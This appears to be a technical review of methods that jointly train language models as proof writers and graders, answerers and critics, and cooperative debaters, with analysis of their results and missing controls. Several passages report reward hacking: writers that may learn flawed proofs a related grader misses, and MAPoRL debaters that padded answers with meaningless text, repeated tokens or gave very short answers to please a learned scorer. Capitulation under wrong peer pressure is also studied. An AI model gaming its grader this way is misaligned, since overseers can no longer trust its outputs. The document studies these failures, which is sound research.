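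Much of this computation may be avoidable. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check progressively smaller parts of a proof and stop as soon as it found an error. On the 2025 IMO problems, the system scored 22 out of 42 points this way, and it used about a quarter fewer tokens than when it checked whole proofs 12 times and scored 17.

By late 2026, DeepSeekMath-V2's results were no longer close to the best. RedNote's dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also solved all six problems. Beyond contests, OpenAI's Astra solved ten open research problems, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Each solution came with a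 certificate from Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, so there is no need to trust a trained grader's judgement of the reasoning.

### The missing frozen-grader run

Shao and colleagues compare the grader before and after meta-verification, short refinement with long refinement, and the finished model with its competitors. They do not train a writer against a frozen grader, so we can't tell how much the later rounds of grader training improved the writer's proofs. A suitable control would freeze the first iteration's grader and give the writer as much training as in the full method.

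The contest scores can't fill this gap, because methods without joint training achieved a similar result. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 repeatedly check and revise proofs, with no further training. With each model, this loop solved five of the six 2025 problems. Selecting the best of 32 proofs without the loop scored only 21 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. These were strong proprietary models, so joint training may still have helped DeepSeek's model catch up with them.

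Qu and colleagues come closest to the missing run. After their small writer had learned from DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, they trained it by reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS-20B as a fixed grader. Its score rose from 33.3 to 44.9 per cent on ProofBench, another set of proof problems, but only from 39.5 to 40.0 on IMO-ProofBench. Training with a fixed grader can evidently improve a writer somewhat. But their grader had a detailed marking scheme for each problem, which DeepSeek's does not, and their writer had already imitated a jointly trained model. Cui and colleagues found that a frozen reward model gets worse at judging an answerer as the answerer improves. This suggests that updating DeepSeek's grader was useful, but their experiment used problems with checkable answers.

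The self-assessment reward also lacks a control. Moshkov and colleagues used DeepSeek's reward for one version of Nemotron but changed the weights on the proof and the self-assessment from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, so only the proof counted. When each version ran the whole search by itself on 30 test problems, this one scored 180 out of 210, and the model it started from scored 162. A model can therefore improve without a reward for self-assessment, though that reward might have made the gain larger.

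### Can the writer and grader share blind spots?

The writer starts each iteration with the grader's weights, so it probably overlooks many of the same errors. Training could make this worse, because a flawed proof that the grader approves earns a high reward, and the writer learns to produce more like it. The automatic procedure then labels the proof 1 because no review found a fault, and the next grader earns a reward for approving it. If each review has no chance of catching the flaw, 64 reviews are no better than one, and meta-verification passes them all.

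In Kirchner and colleagues' prover–verifier game, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, which may also be because the two models resembled each other. DeepSeek's writer never has the task of fooling the grader, which should reduce the problem, but it still gets a higher reward whenever the grader misses a flaw.

Human judgement is the main safeguard. Mathematicians scored the proofs used to train the first grader, helped label later ones and compared automatic labels with their own judgements. They also graded the final contest proofs. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 reviews, and when a proof fell short, the model had usually found a real fault in it. This is encouraging, but only four problems across the three contests fell short, which is too few to show how often a flawed proof passes review.

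Human scores can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that human annotators had approved but GPT-5 had rejected, and found that nine contained critical errors. When the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected 20 human-approved proofs, 18 of its objections were baseless. Invented faults are evidently a serious problem for weaker graders, and meta-verification is a sensible defence against them.

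Moshkov and colleagues' tests show more directly what related graders miss. They had three versions of Nemotron, which differed in their final training, each review 300 proofs eight times. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) provided the reference scores. The version trained by supervised fine-tuning approved eight wrong proofs in every review, and the version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of these. Models with a common origin can therefore catch some of each other's errors, although requiring both to approve a proof in every review also rejected 81 per cent of the correct proofs. One wrong proof, which relied on a false claim of symmetry, got full marks in all 24 reviews but zero from the jury.

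At the 2026 IMO, however, the outside jury and the Nemotron graders both gave too much credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, so both estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official score. A grader from another company may catch errors that a related one misses, but it can also make the same mistake.

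## ACC-Collab and MALT: an answerer and a reviewer trained for conversation

DeepSeek's grader scores a finished proof, and the writer learns from the score. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a critic to discuss a question with the answerer, without giving a score. The critic's training depends only on whether the answerer then gets the question right.

A conversation has five rounds. In the first, the answerer answers the question and the critic comments. In each later round, the answerer sees the question, its own previous answer and the critic's latest comment, and answers again. Only the fifth answer counts. The experiments use three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Both roles start from the same model and then learn separately.

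The critic learns first, with the untrained answerer as its partner. The answerer then learns to respond to the trained critic. This cycle could be repeated, but Estornell and colleagues found that one pass was usually enough to produce a good pair.

### Which messages become training pairs

A comment in the second round may affect an answer in the fifth, so the method values each message by the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the conversation up to that point. It estimates this probability by simulating one more round several times and taking the share of correct answers.

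A weak model might take many attempts to write a good message by chance, so Estornell and colleagues steer the conversation to get the pairs that DPO needs. Besides its natural message, the model writes one with the right answer in its prompt as the position to support, and one with a wrong answer. With a threshold ε, they apply this rule:

- if value(steered right) − value(natural) ≥ ε, prefer the message steered right to the natural one;
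- if value(natural) − value(steered wrong) ≥ ε, prefer the natural message to the one steered wrong;
- otherwise, discard all three.

*SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reran the method with ten simulated continuations per message and a threshold of 0.6. The following example uses those settings with invented counts. A question from the *ACC-Collab* appendix is about how people who had gone through a severe initiation rated the group they joined. The right answer is that they found it more interesting, but the answerer chose "less interesting".

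Suppose the critic's natural comment agrees, and only one of the ten continuations that follow ends with the right answer. When the critic is steered towards the right answer, it objects, and eight of ten continuations end with the right answer. The gap is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the method makes the objection the preferred output and the agreement the rejected one. If the objection had led to only six right answers, the gap would have been 0.5 and the method would have dropped the example.

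Suppose the answerer was right from the start. Nine of ten continuations reach the right answer after the critic's natural comment, but only two of ten do after a comment steered towards a wrong answer. The gap is again 0.7, but this time the critic learns to prefer its natural comment to the misleading objection.

If five of the ten natural continuations succeed, the success rate is 0.5, so no steered message can raise or lower it by 0.6. The pairs therefore come from conversations already heading clearly towards a right or a wrong answer, and they can be scarce. With Phi-4-mini, Ren and colleagues got between 276 and 533 pairs for each critic from 1,531 questions.

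Unlike Critique-RL, ACC-Collab does not separately reward the critic for correctly judging whether an answer is right. A poor argument counts as a good comment if it happens to move the answerer to the right answer. The steered critic is also given the right answer, which it won't have at test time, so it could learn to object confidently without learning when to object.

### What each trained role contributes

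Estornell and colleagues measured each partner's contribution by replacing one member of a trained pair with its untrained version. The table gives accuracy in per cent after five rounds. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, MMLU covers academic subjects, BBH contains various hard reasoning tasks, and SciQ and ARC are multiple-choice sets. In the untrained debate, four copies of the model read one another's answers and revise their own.

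| Model | Dataset | Untrained debate | Critic trained | Answerer trained | Both trained | Both, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | BoolQ | 81.1 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| | MMLU | 63.5 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| | BBH | 51.4 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| | SciQ | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| | ARC | 87.4 | 86.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Mistral | BoolQ | 79.8 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
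| | MMLU | 56.2 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 67.2 |
| | BBH | 46.2 | 51.8 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| | SciQ | 85.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| | ARC | 82.3 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-2 | BoolQ | 75.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| | MMLU | 57.8 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| | BBH | 44.9 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| | SciQ | 90.3 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| | ARC | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

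With Llama-3 on BoolQ, the trained critic adds 2.3 points to the untrained debate and the trained answerer adds 5.6. Together they add 7.6, almost the sum of the two. For most other combinations of model and dataset, the joint gain falls further short of the sum. Averaged over all fifteen combinations, the trained critic adds 2.3 points, the trained answerer 3.1, and both together only 3.7.

The trained pair scores higher than both versions with only one trained role in nine of the fifteen rows, but by a point or more in only three. With Llama-3 on MMLU, it scores slightly below both, though the differences are within the margins of error. Gemma-2 on MMLU is a real failure, with the pair scoring 6.8 points below the untrained debate. Most of the drop comes from training the answerer, which scores 51.9 per cent even with an untrained critic.

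The baseline weakens these comparisons because it is a debate among four copies of the model, with no critic, instead of the same pair left untrained. Ren and colleagues ran both the debate and the untrained pair, and the two average accuracies were within 0.7 points of each other for each of five models. The choice of baseline therefore matters little on average, but it can matter for a single model and dataset. On BoolQ, their untrained Llama-3 pair scored 2.0 points below the debate. If that difference also held in the original experiment, the interaction there would be −2.3 points instead of −0.3, and the two gains would no longer look nearly additive.

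The column for the trained answerer is also an imperfect one-role control, because that answerer learned to respond to a trained critic but was tested with an untrained one. An answerer trained with the untrained critic from the start might have done better. The critic's column is closer to a proper control, since the critic learned with an untrained answerer. But this also means that the critic in the full pair has never trained on the trained answerer's mistakes.

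A second round of training lets the critic adapt. It raised Mistral's accuracy on every dataset, including by 8.2 points on BBH and 6.2 on MMLU, but lowered accuracy on three of the five datasets for each of the other models. Estornell and colleagues use held-out questions to check whether another round does harm. The one-role versions had only one round, so Mistral's large gains could come from extra training rather than from the two roles adapting to each other.

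### Critics that agree too easily

The untrained critics were too agreeable. In the initiation example, the untrained critic called the wrong answer correct and added a supporting detail. The trained critic argued for "more interesting", saying that shared discomfort can bring a group together. Estornell and colleagues saw this change across many conversations. The trained answerer's responses became more accurate, but their style did not noticeably change.

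All the published examples of the trained critic start from a wrong answer, so we can't tell from them whether it also objects to right ones. Some of its objections are also weak. On a question about the hurricane season, it argued that the season doesn't start in spring because storm activity peaks in late summer, but a season can start long before its peak.

As a wider check on the reasoning, GPT-4o rated the steps in 500 conversations that had ended in a right answer. Training usually improved the ratings or left them about the same. On BBH, the share of sound steps rose from 53.8 to 81.8 per cent with Mistral, but with Llama-3 it fell from 61.0 to 57.5 per cent, and then to 51.9 after the second round.

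### The same method against an untrained pair

Ren and colleagues supply the missing baseline and also test whether the training transfers. Estornell and colleagues had trained and tested on the same task, but Ren and colleagues trained each pair only on MMLU questions and tested it on all five datasets. Compared with untrained pairs of the same kind, average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points across the five models, or 1.0 point overall.

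Llama-3 did not improve on BoolQ this time, scoring 76.5 per cent with training and 76.8 without. Its large gain in the original experiment probably came mostly from practice on BoolQ itself. Gemma-2 improved on MMLU from 57.7 to 58.6 per cent, so the method does not always cause the collapse seen there earlier. Each figure comes from a single run, and another run could change differences this small.

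Their own system, SEPAL, uses three answerer–critic pairs with different instructions. The pairs never see one another's conversations, and the system takes a majority vote over their final answers. Adding the training stages one at a time gives these averages over the five models and five datasets:

| Three pairs with a majority vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answerers after supervised fine-tuning, no critics | 72.34 |
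| The same answerers with untrained critics | 75.74 |
| The same answerers with trained critics | 76.30 |
| Answerers also trained by DPO, with trained critics | 76.31 |

Adding untrained critics raises the score by 3.4 points, training them adds about 0.6, and training the answerers to respond to them adds almost nothing. Part of the 3.4 points may come from extra computation, since each answerer writes five answers instead of one and reads four comments, and no run without critics uses the same amount. The table also lacks a run that pairs the DPO-trained answerers with untrained critics, so it can't show whether training the answerers and training the critics interact.

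The first exchange with a critic provides 89 per cent of the complete system's improvement over its first answers. Later rounds still correct some wrong answers, but they change nearly as many from right to wrong. By the last round, the system has corrected 28 per cent of its wrong answers and changed almost 6 per cent of its right ones to wrong.

### MALT's tree of attempts

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) replaces the open-ended conversation with three fixed turns. A generator answers the question, a verifier criticises the answer, and a refiner reads both and writes the final answer. All three start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each has its own trained adapter.

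The training data, collected before any role has changed, come from a branching tree. For each question, the generator writes three answers. The verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final answers for each critique, which makes 27 final answers in all. The method then passes credit backwards:

- a final answer is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong;
- a critique is worth the average of its three final answers;
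- a first answer is worth the average of its three critiques.

An output counts as good if its value is above 0.5. Suppose an answer gets three critiques, each followed by three final answers, of which three, two and none are right. The critiques are worth 1, 2/3 and 0, so the verifier learns to prefer either of the first two to the third. The original answer is worth their average, 5/9, so it counts as good even if it was wrong. The generator can therefore learn to imitate a wrong answer that the other roles usually repair.

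Each role first learns from its good outputs by supervised fine-tuning. The verifier and refiner then train by DPO on pairs of good and bad outputs. Motwani and colleagues did not use DPO for the generator because it lowered accuracy on MATH from 52.25 to 51.25 per cent.

Three final answers are a small sample for judging a critique. Suppose one critique leads to a right answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. With three attempts each, the better critique has a 65 per cent chance of counting as good and the worse one a 35 per cent chance. When the two fall on opposite sides of the cut-off and form a pair, the worse critique is labelled the better one about 23 per cent of the time. The ten continuations and wide threshold in the *ACC-Collab* rerun would exclude nearly all such close cases.

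More sampling would not fix the usual weakness of crediting every role for the final answer. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *MarsRL* that a false objection to a right answer earns full credit if the final answer is still right.

The trained verifier nonetheless learned to check more than the arithmetic. In one problem, Billy has two sisters and twice as many brothers, and shares twelve sodas equally among them. In the first answer, Billy had only two brothers, and each of the four siblings got three sodas. The untrained verifier repeated the wrong count, confirmed that 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and approved the answer. The trained verifier went back to the question, counted four brothers and found that each of the six siblings gets two sodas.

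### MALT's results role by role

The trained system runs three times on each question and takes a majority vote. Every result in the table uses three votes. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions.

| Set-up | MATH | CSQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator alone | 52.50 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| Three untrained roles | 53.50 | 79.00 | 87.00 |
| Trained generator alone | 54.00 | 78.75 | 84.75 |
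| Three roles, generator untrained | 54.25 | 78.75 | 87.00 |
| Three roles, verifier untrained | 54.50 | 76.75 | 85.75 |
| Three roles, refiner untrained | 55.25 | 75.50 | 86.25 |
| Three trained roles | 57.25 | 81.50 | 90.50 |

Motwani and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.66 per cent on MATH, 9.40 per cent on CSQA and 7.42 per cent on GSM8K. These figures compare the full trained system, which generates nine outputs and takes a vote, with a single answer from an untrained model. The trained system scores 3.75, 2.5 and 3.5 points higher, respectively, than a system with three untrained roles that also uses voting.

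Without the vote, that advantage disappears. The trained roles score 52.25, 77.50 and 83.50 per cent, and the untrained ones 51.75, 77.50 and 84.75. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to occasional hallucinations, which voting filters out. Since the trained system needs a vote to beat the untrained one, training has probably made it less consistent, even though it can solve more problems.

MALT's results by role look quite different from those of *ACC-Collab*. On CSQA and GSM8K, training two of the three roles does no better than training none, and the benefit appears only when all three are trained. Taken at face value, this is a large positive interaction. But the verifier and refiner learned from the untrained generator's answers, so it is hard to see why they should work badly with that generator.

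Much of the difference in scores may be due to chance. Each score is an average of four runs on random subsets of the test questions. All the scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, which is consistent with subsets of 100 questions. If the subsets were that size, an accuracy near 55 per cent would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, similar to the differences between the scores.

Gains were larger in two further tests. The system trained on GSM8K scored 84.75 per cent on a harder variant whose problems have an extra clause, compared with 75.25 for three untrained roles with a vote. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.25. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, training raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.25 to 74.50 per cent, and in this case it also helped without the vote. DPO on the generator alone reached 68.75, so a good part of that gain did not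 need the other roles.

### Training fewer roles, or rewarding each role separately

The later paper *How to Train a Leader* (Estornell, Ton et al., 2025) shares two authors with *ACC-Collab* and argues that training several models together takes too much compute. Its method freezes three ordinary models and trains only a fourth, the leader, which reads their answers and writes its own. Even without the other models' answers, the leader outperformed a model trained with ordinary single-model GRPO.

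Motwani and colleagues instead suggested replacing their fixed dataset with reinforcement learning on fresh conversations. *MAPoRL* (2025) trains collaborating models together in this way, and Liu and colleagues do the same with a solver, a verifier and a corrector. To avoid rewarding false objections, they reward the solver and the corrector each for its own correct answer, and the verifier for a correct verdict.

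All three roles share one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Before training, the loop of checking and correcting slightly lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025, from 86.5 to 85.6 per cent. The controls train the same model on the outputs of only some roles:

| Outputs used for training | AIME 2025, full loop | BeyondAIME, full loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 63.3 |
| Solver's | 90.8 | 66.0 |
| Verifier's and corrector's | 91.7 | 71.1 |
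| All three roles' | 93.3 | 73.8 |

Training on every role gives the best result on both AIME and BeyondAIME. On BeyondAIME, the gain equals the sum of the gains from training only on the solver's outputs and training only on checking and correcting. On AIME, where there was less room to improve, it is 3.6 points below that sum. But because the roles share weights, training on one also changes the others. Training only on checking and correcting raised the accuracy of the solver's first answers on AIME to 90.4 per cent, compared with 89.5 per cent after training only on the solver's outputs.

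Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning learned in one role carried over to the others. The solver's average output grew from 19,000 to 28,000 tokens in that run, compared with about 23,000 when training used only its own outputs. Some of the benefit of training a critic may therefore come from longer reasoning, which a solver could also learn alone.

A cleaner test combines the trained verifier and corrector with the original solver. This system scored 91.7 per cent on AIME and 71.6 per cent on BeyondAIME, and replacing the original solver with the trained one added only 1.6 and 2.2 points. The same verifier and corrector raised DeepSeek V3.1-Think's accuracy on AIME from 86.2 to 91.2 per cent, although they had never trained on its answers.

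## MAPoRL and later work: debaters trained together to reach one answer

In *cooperative debate*, every model answers the question, whereas in ACC-Collab only one of the two does. Each debater then reads what the others wrote and answers again, and after a few turns a majority vote usually decides the group's answer. Unlike in competitive debate, no debater has a side to defend. Each debater also criticizes the others, mostly by giving a new answer.

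*MAPoRL*, which appeared in February 2025, gives an example in which debate led to a correct answer that a vote over the first answers could not have produced. Three copies of Phi-3-mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters, were asked how many limbs a person grows in fifteen days after drinking a serum that adds an arm every three days and a leg every five. They answered 2, 12 and 4. Two had found the right numbers of arms and legs, five and three, but neither had added them. After reading these answers, the untrained copies gave three more wrong ones, while copies trained for debate all gave the correct answer, 8.

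### Rewarding an answer for what follows it

MAPoRL first trains a scorer, a copy of the model with an extra output layer that estimates, after each token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. The scorer learns from solutions labelled right or wrong. It judges about 91 per cent of solutions correctly on GSM8K and 92 per cent on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether a passage supports, contradicts or leaves open a given statement. The scorer's weights don't change while the debaters learn.

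An answer's reward combines its own score with the scores of all the debaters' later answers. With V for the score, t for the current turn and γ for the weight on later turns,

reward = [ V(own answer at t) + Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × (mean V of all answers at turn k) ] / (1 + Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ),

where k runs over the turns after t.

Suppose debaters A and B each answer over three turns, with γ = 1. A's second answer is wrong and scores 0.3, but it contains an idea that B uses. On the third turn, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.9, a mean of 0.65. A's second answer then earns (0.3 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.475. If the reward counted only A's own answers, it would earn (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35. The list of training settings includes the version that counts only a debater's own answers, so it is uncertain how much this credit for influence contributed to the results.

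All the debaters learn at the same time through PPO. Each has a separate adapter and value network for every turn, and the other debaters' messages form part of its prompt. Training against a learned scorer led the debaters to write very short answers, fill answers with meaningless text on ANLI, repeat tokens and add stray characters after the final answer. The researchers discouraged each of these habits as it appeared, mostly with penalties.

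### What the trained debaters learned

The researchers left the first turn untrained, so any gain must come from how the debaters use one another's answers. The table shows percentage accuracy for three debaters trained on one task and tested on the other.

| Test | Debaters | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
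| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI | Trained on GSM8K | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

On GSM8K, the trained debaters finish 8.0 points ahead of the untrained ones. Of that gap, 4.3 points come from the trained debaters improving on their first answers, and 3.7 come from the untrained debaters getting worse.

Training did not make the models better at answering questions on their own. Given only the question, the original model scored 60.9 per cent on GSM8K, and the adapters trained for the second and third turns scored 60.4 and 61.1 per cent. So the debaters seem to have learned something about revising answers that carried over between two quite different tasks.

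The debaters may partly have learned to trust the scorer. The debate prompt shows each debater the scorer's estimates for its own previous answer and everyone else's, and describes them as generally reliable. If a scorer trained on GSM8K supplied the estimates in the transfer test, debaters trained on ANLI could do well by choosing answers with high estimates. A useful control would be to pick the answer with the highest score.

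Supervised fine-tuning on good debates lowered accuracy by about 11 points on both the second and third turns, to 57.8 and 52.5 per cent respectively. The researchers generated 12,800 debates with untrained models and trained on the best 1,280 that ended in a right answer.

### Is training one debater enough?

*MAPoRL* claims that training a single model is not enough to produce effective collaboration. It supports this with a simple game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to collaborate or act alone. Acting alone earns a reward of R_ind and collaborating earns a smaller reward, R_col, but once both players have collaborated in enough turns, each receives a reward of 1 in every later turn.

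In the two-turn version, one joint turn is enough. If a fixed partner collaborates with probability π, the learner should collaborate on the first turn when

(1 − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col.

With R_ind = 0.5 and R_col = 0.3, this requires π to be at least 0.4, so a learner whose partner collaborates only 30 per cent of the time would act alone. When both players learn, they settle on collaboration if 1 > 3R_ind − 2R_col. (The proof in the appendix gives this condition, while the main text has the two rewards swapped.) With the same rewards, the right-hand side is 0.9, so they collaborate.

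But the condition for two learners to collaborate is almost exactly the condition for a lone learner whose fixed partner collaborates half the time (π = 0.5). If the partner collaborates at least that often, a lone learner will collaborate whenever two learners would, so training both players helps only if the partner starts out less cooperative than that.

In simulations with ten and twenty turns, the lone learner did collaborate less, even with partners that collaborated 50 to 70 per cent of the time. These partners chose at random, whatever the learner did, and the hardest ten-turn games required nine joint turns. A partner that collaborates 70 per cent of the time has only a 15 per cent chance of doing so in at least nine of ten turns, so the learner has little reason to try in those games. A frozen language model, by contrast, reads the other debater's answer and can change its own.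 The paper and its appendices report no run in which one language model learns while its partner stays frozen, so the claim remains untested for language models that debate.

### Giving up a right answer

Debate can also spread mistakes through *capitulation*, in which a model gives up a correct answer because a peer or critic wrongly disagrees. The pressure to capitulate is greatest when most of the group is wrong.

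*MAPoRL* tries to reduce it with bonuses and penalties. In one setting, when the majority is wrong, a debater's reward goes up by 2 if it changes from a wrong answer to the right one, and down by 2 if it drops the right answer. Another setting does the same when the majority is right. The table gives the percentage of each kind of change.

| Change of answer | No bonus | Bonus under a wrong majority | Bonus under a right majority |
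|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, majority wrong | 5.63 | 5.63 | 5.21 |
| Right to wrong, majority right | 5.29 | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Wrong to right, majority wrong | 12.44 | 12.41 | 12.59 |
| Wrong to right, majority right | 22.86 | 22.72 | 21.94 |

The bonus aimed at capitulation did not change the rate of capitulation. The rate fell slightly, to 5.21 per cent, under the other bonus, which mainly stopped debaters from abandoning right answers that the majority shared.

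*MAPoRL* nonetheless reports that the bonus brings a 2.57 per cent improvement under a wrong majority, measured as repairs minus losses. That figure is calculated from a difference of 6.61 points without the bonus, but the shares in the table give 12.44 − 5.63 = 6.81. The difference with the bonus is 6.78, so there was no improvement. This is not very surprising, because the ordinary reward already favours keeping a right answer, and a larger penalty for dropping it doesn't help a debater recognise which answer is right.

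The researchers also tried bonuses for influencing the majority. One bonus rewarded wrong answers that led the group to a right one. This appears to have reduced the share of cases in which a wrong answer preceded a right majority turning wrong, from 4.53 to 3.60 per cent. But the share in which a wrong answer preceded a wrong majority turning right also fell, from 2.26 to 1.61 per cent.

### Learning from the majority's answer

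Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) obtained gains from supervised fine-tuning alone in *Multiagent Finetuning*, a month before *MAPoRL*. Their method makes six copies of a model. Three copies, the generators, write first answers, and the other three, the critics, read those answers and write new ones. The group's final majority vote serves as the label, so training needs no known correct answers. Each generator learns from its own first answers that agree with the vote. Each critic learns from debates that ended in agreement with the vote, including some that started with a different answer and some with the same one.

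This procedure could teach debaters to give up right answers. When the vote is wrong, the procedure counts a debater's switch from the right answer to the majority's wrong one as a successful correction. A debater that kept the right answer contributes nothing to the training, because its answer doesn't match the vote. Such cases are probably common on hard problems, since debate among copies of Phi-3 without this training got only 53.4 per cent of the MATH test problems right.

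Even so, accuracy rose after training on just 500 problems. The table gives results on easier MATH problems, in per cent.

| Model | Untrained debate | Only generators trained | One trained model in every role | Generators and critics trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral | 18.2 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

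Training critics as well as generators added between 2.2 and 9.8 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, but the fully trained group also came first on arithmetic and GSM8K with all four models, so chance is unlikely to explain the general pattern. No run trained only the critics, so the interaction between the roles is unknown.

For all four models, using one fine-tuned model in every role worked better than training only the generators, though the difference was tiny for Phi-3 and Mistral. The specialised group beat the single fine-tuned model by 2.0 to 5.0 points, but it had six models to train instead of one. Over five rounds of training with Phi-3, the specialised group's accuracy rose from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent, while the single model's peaked after one round and then declined. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since models that learn from their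 own separate answers continue to disagree in useful ways, whereas copies of one model become more alike.

These results show that supervised fine-tuning does not always fail as it did in *MAPoRL*'s experiment. The two methods select and divide their training examples differently, and *MAPoRL* tried only one simple selection rule.

### A model that debates itself

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains only one model. The model first answers each problem eight times. For some problems, it then sees two of its own answers, one presented as its earlier reply and the other as another agent's, and writes several second answers. First and second answers both earn +1 if right and −1 if wrong. Unlike in MAPoRL, a first answer gets no credit for its effect on the second. The more successful version pairs an answer that reaches the model's most common result with one that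 reaches its second most common result.

The reasoning behind the method starts from a mathematical model in which each debater holds imaginary votes for the possible answers. Its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the votes. Reading the other debaters adds votes for what they said. If they are right as often as the debater itself, this does not change its expected share for the right answer, so talking alone brings no average gain. Liu and colleagues add votes from the debater's own critique of what it has read. The expected share p then changes by

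δ / (existing votes + new votes),

where δ is the number of critique votes for the right answer minus the number that would have matched the existing share.

Suppose a debater has 10 votes, 6 of them for the right answer. It reads five answers, three of them right, and its critique adds five votes, four of them for the right answer. Then δ = 4 − 5 × 0.6 = 1, and p rises from 0.6 to 13/20, or 0.65. With the same δ, the next round would add 1/30, because the total would have grown to 30 votes. The debaters also become more alike as they read the same text. If the correlation between five debaters' answers is 0.5, the bound on the vote's error is the same as for 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent voters. For both reasons, most of the benefit should come early.

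The control applies the same reinforcement learning to first answers only. The table gives the average accuracy of five copies on four mathematics tests, before and after one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: after debate | Self-debate training: vote | Self-debate training: after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
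| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

With the two larger models, debate adds almost nothing after ordinary training but adds 3.5 and 4.9 points after self-debate training. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because a four-billion-parameter model given 125 steps of self-debate training reached 55.8 per cent after debate, compared with 52.9 per cent for 200 steps of ordinary training. At the stated batch sizes, the shorter run used about 384,000 training responses and the longer one about 410,000.

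Liu and colleagues also measured how often the four-billion-parameter model changed its answer. Changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3 to 2.2 per cent on average, and changes from wrong to right rose from 5.3 to 9.4 per cent. The measurements don't separate cases where the majority was wrong from other cases, but they suggest that practice with conflicting answers reduces capitulation more than *MAPoRL*'s bonuses did.

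Trained debaters still sometimes capitulate. When asked to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), some gave the right answer, 2k + 2, but later switched to 2, which is only the coefficient of k. The wrong answers came with much longer reasoning, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this text dominated what the debaters read. On the other three test sets, accuracy generally rose in the early rounds and then fell.

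*MAPoRL* claims that models need to train together. In a test with mixed groups, three copies of Qwen3-4B trained by self-debate and two trained ordinarily scored 56.9 per cent after debate, close to the 57.7 per cent for five self-debate-trained copies. The self-debate-trained copies could outvote the other two in the mixed group. Even so, a model can evidently learn to debate without training alongside the partners it later meets.

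### Training generators before critics

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) first trains three generators and freezes them. It then trains three critics to read the generators' answers and write better ones. All six are adapters on the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

Apart from a small term for length, the critic's advantage is

2 × (1 if the critic's answer is right, otherwise 0) − 2 × (share of generators that were right).

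A right answer is worth +2 if all three generators failed and 0 if all three succeeded. A wrong answer is worth 0 if they all failed and −2 if they all succeeded. As when Xi and colleagues subtracted the original answer's correctness, the subtraction doesn't change which answers the training favours on average, although it seems to encourage critics to correct failed answers and discourage them from making right ones wrong. It can still affect the noise in the updates and how much each problem counts. With the ordinary GRPO advantage, average accuracy on five mathematics sets was 41.1 per cent instead of 41.9, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

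Six untrained copies in the same debate scored 39.9 per cent, so training added 2.0 points. Without debate, the trained generators scored 36.7 per cent and the original model 36.1. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6 per cent of questions, compared with 18.5 per cent for untrained critics. These results suggest the critics contributed much of the gain, but Pulici and colleagues did not test trained generators with untrained critics, or the reverse.

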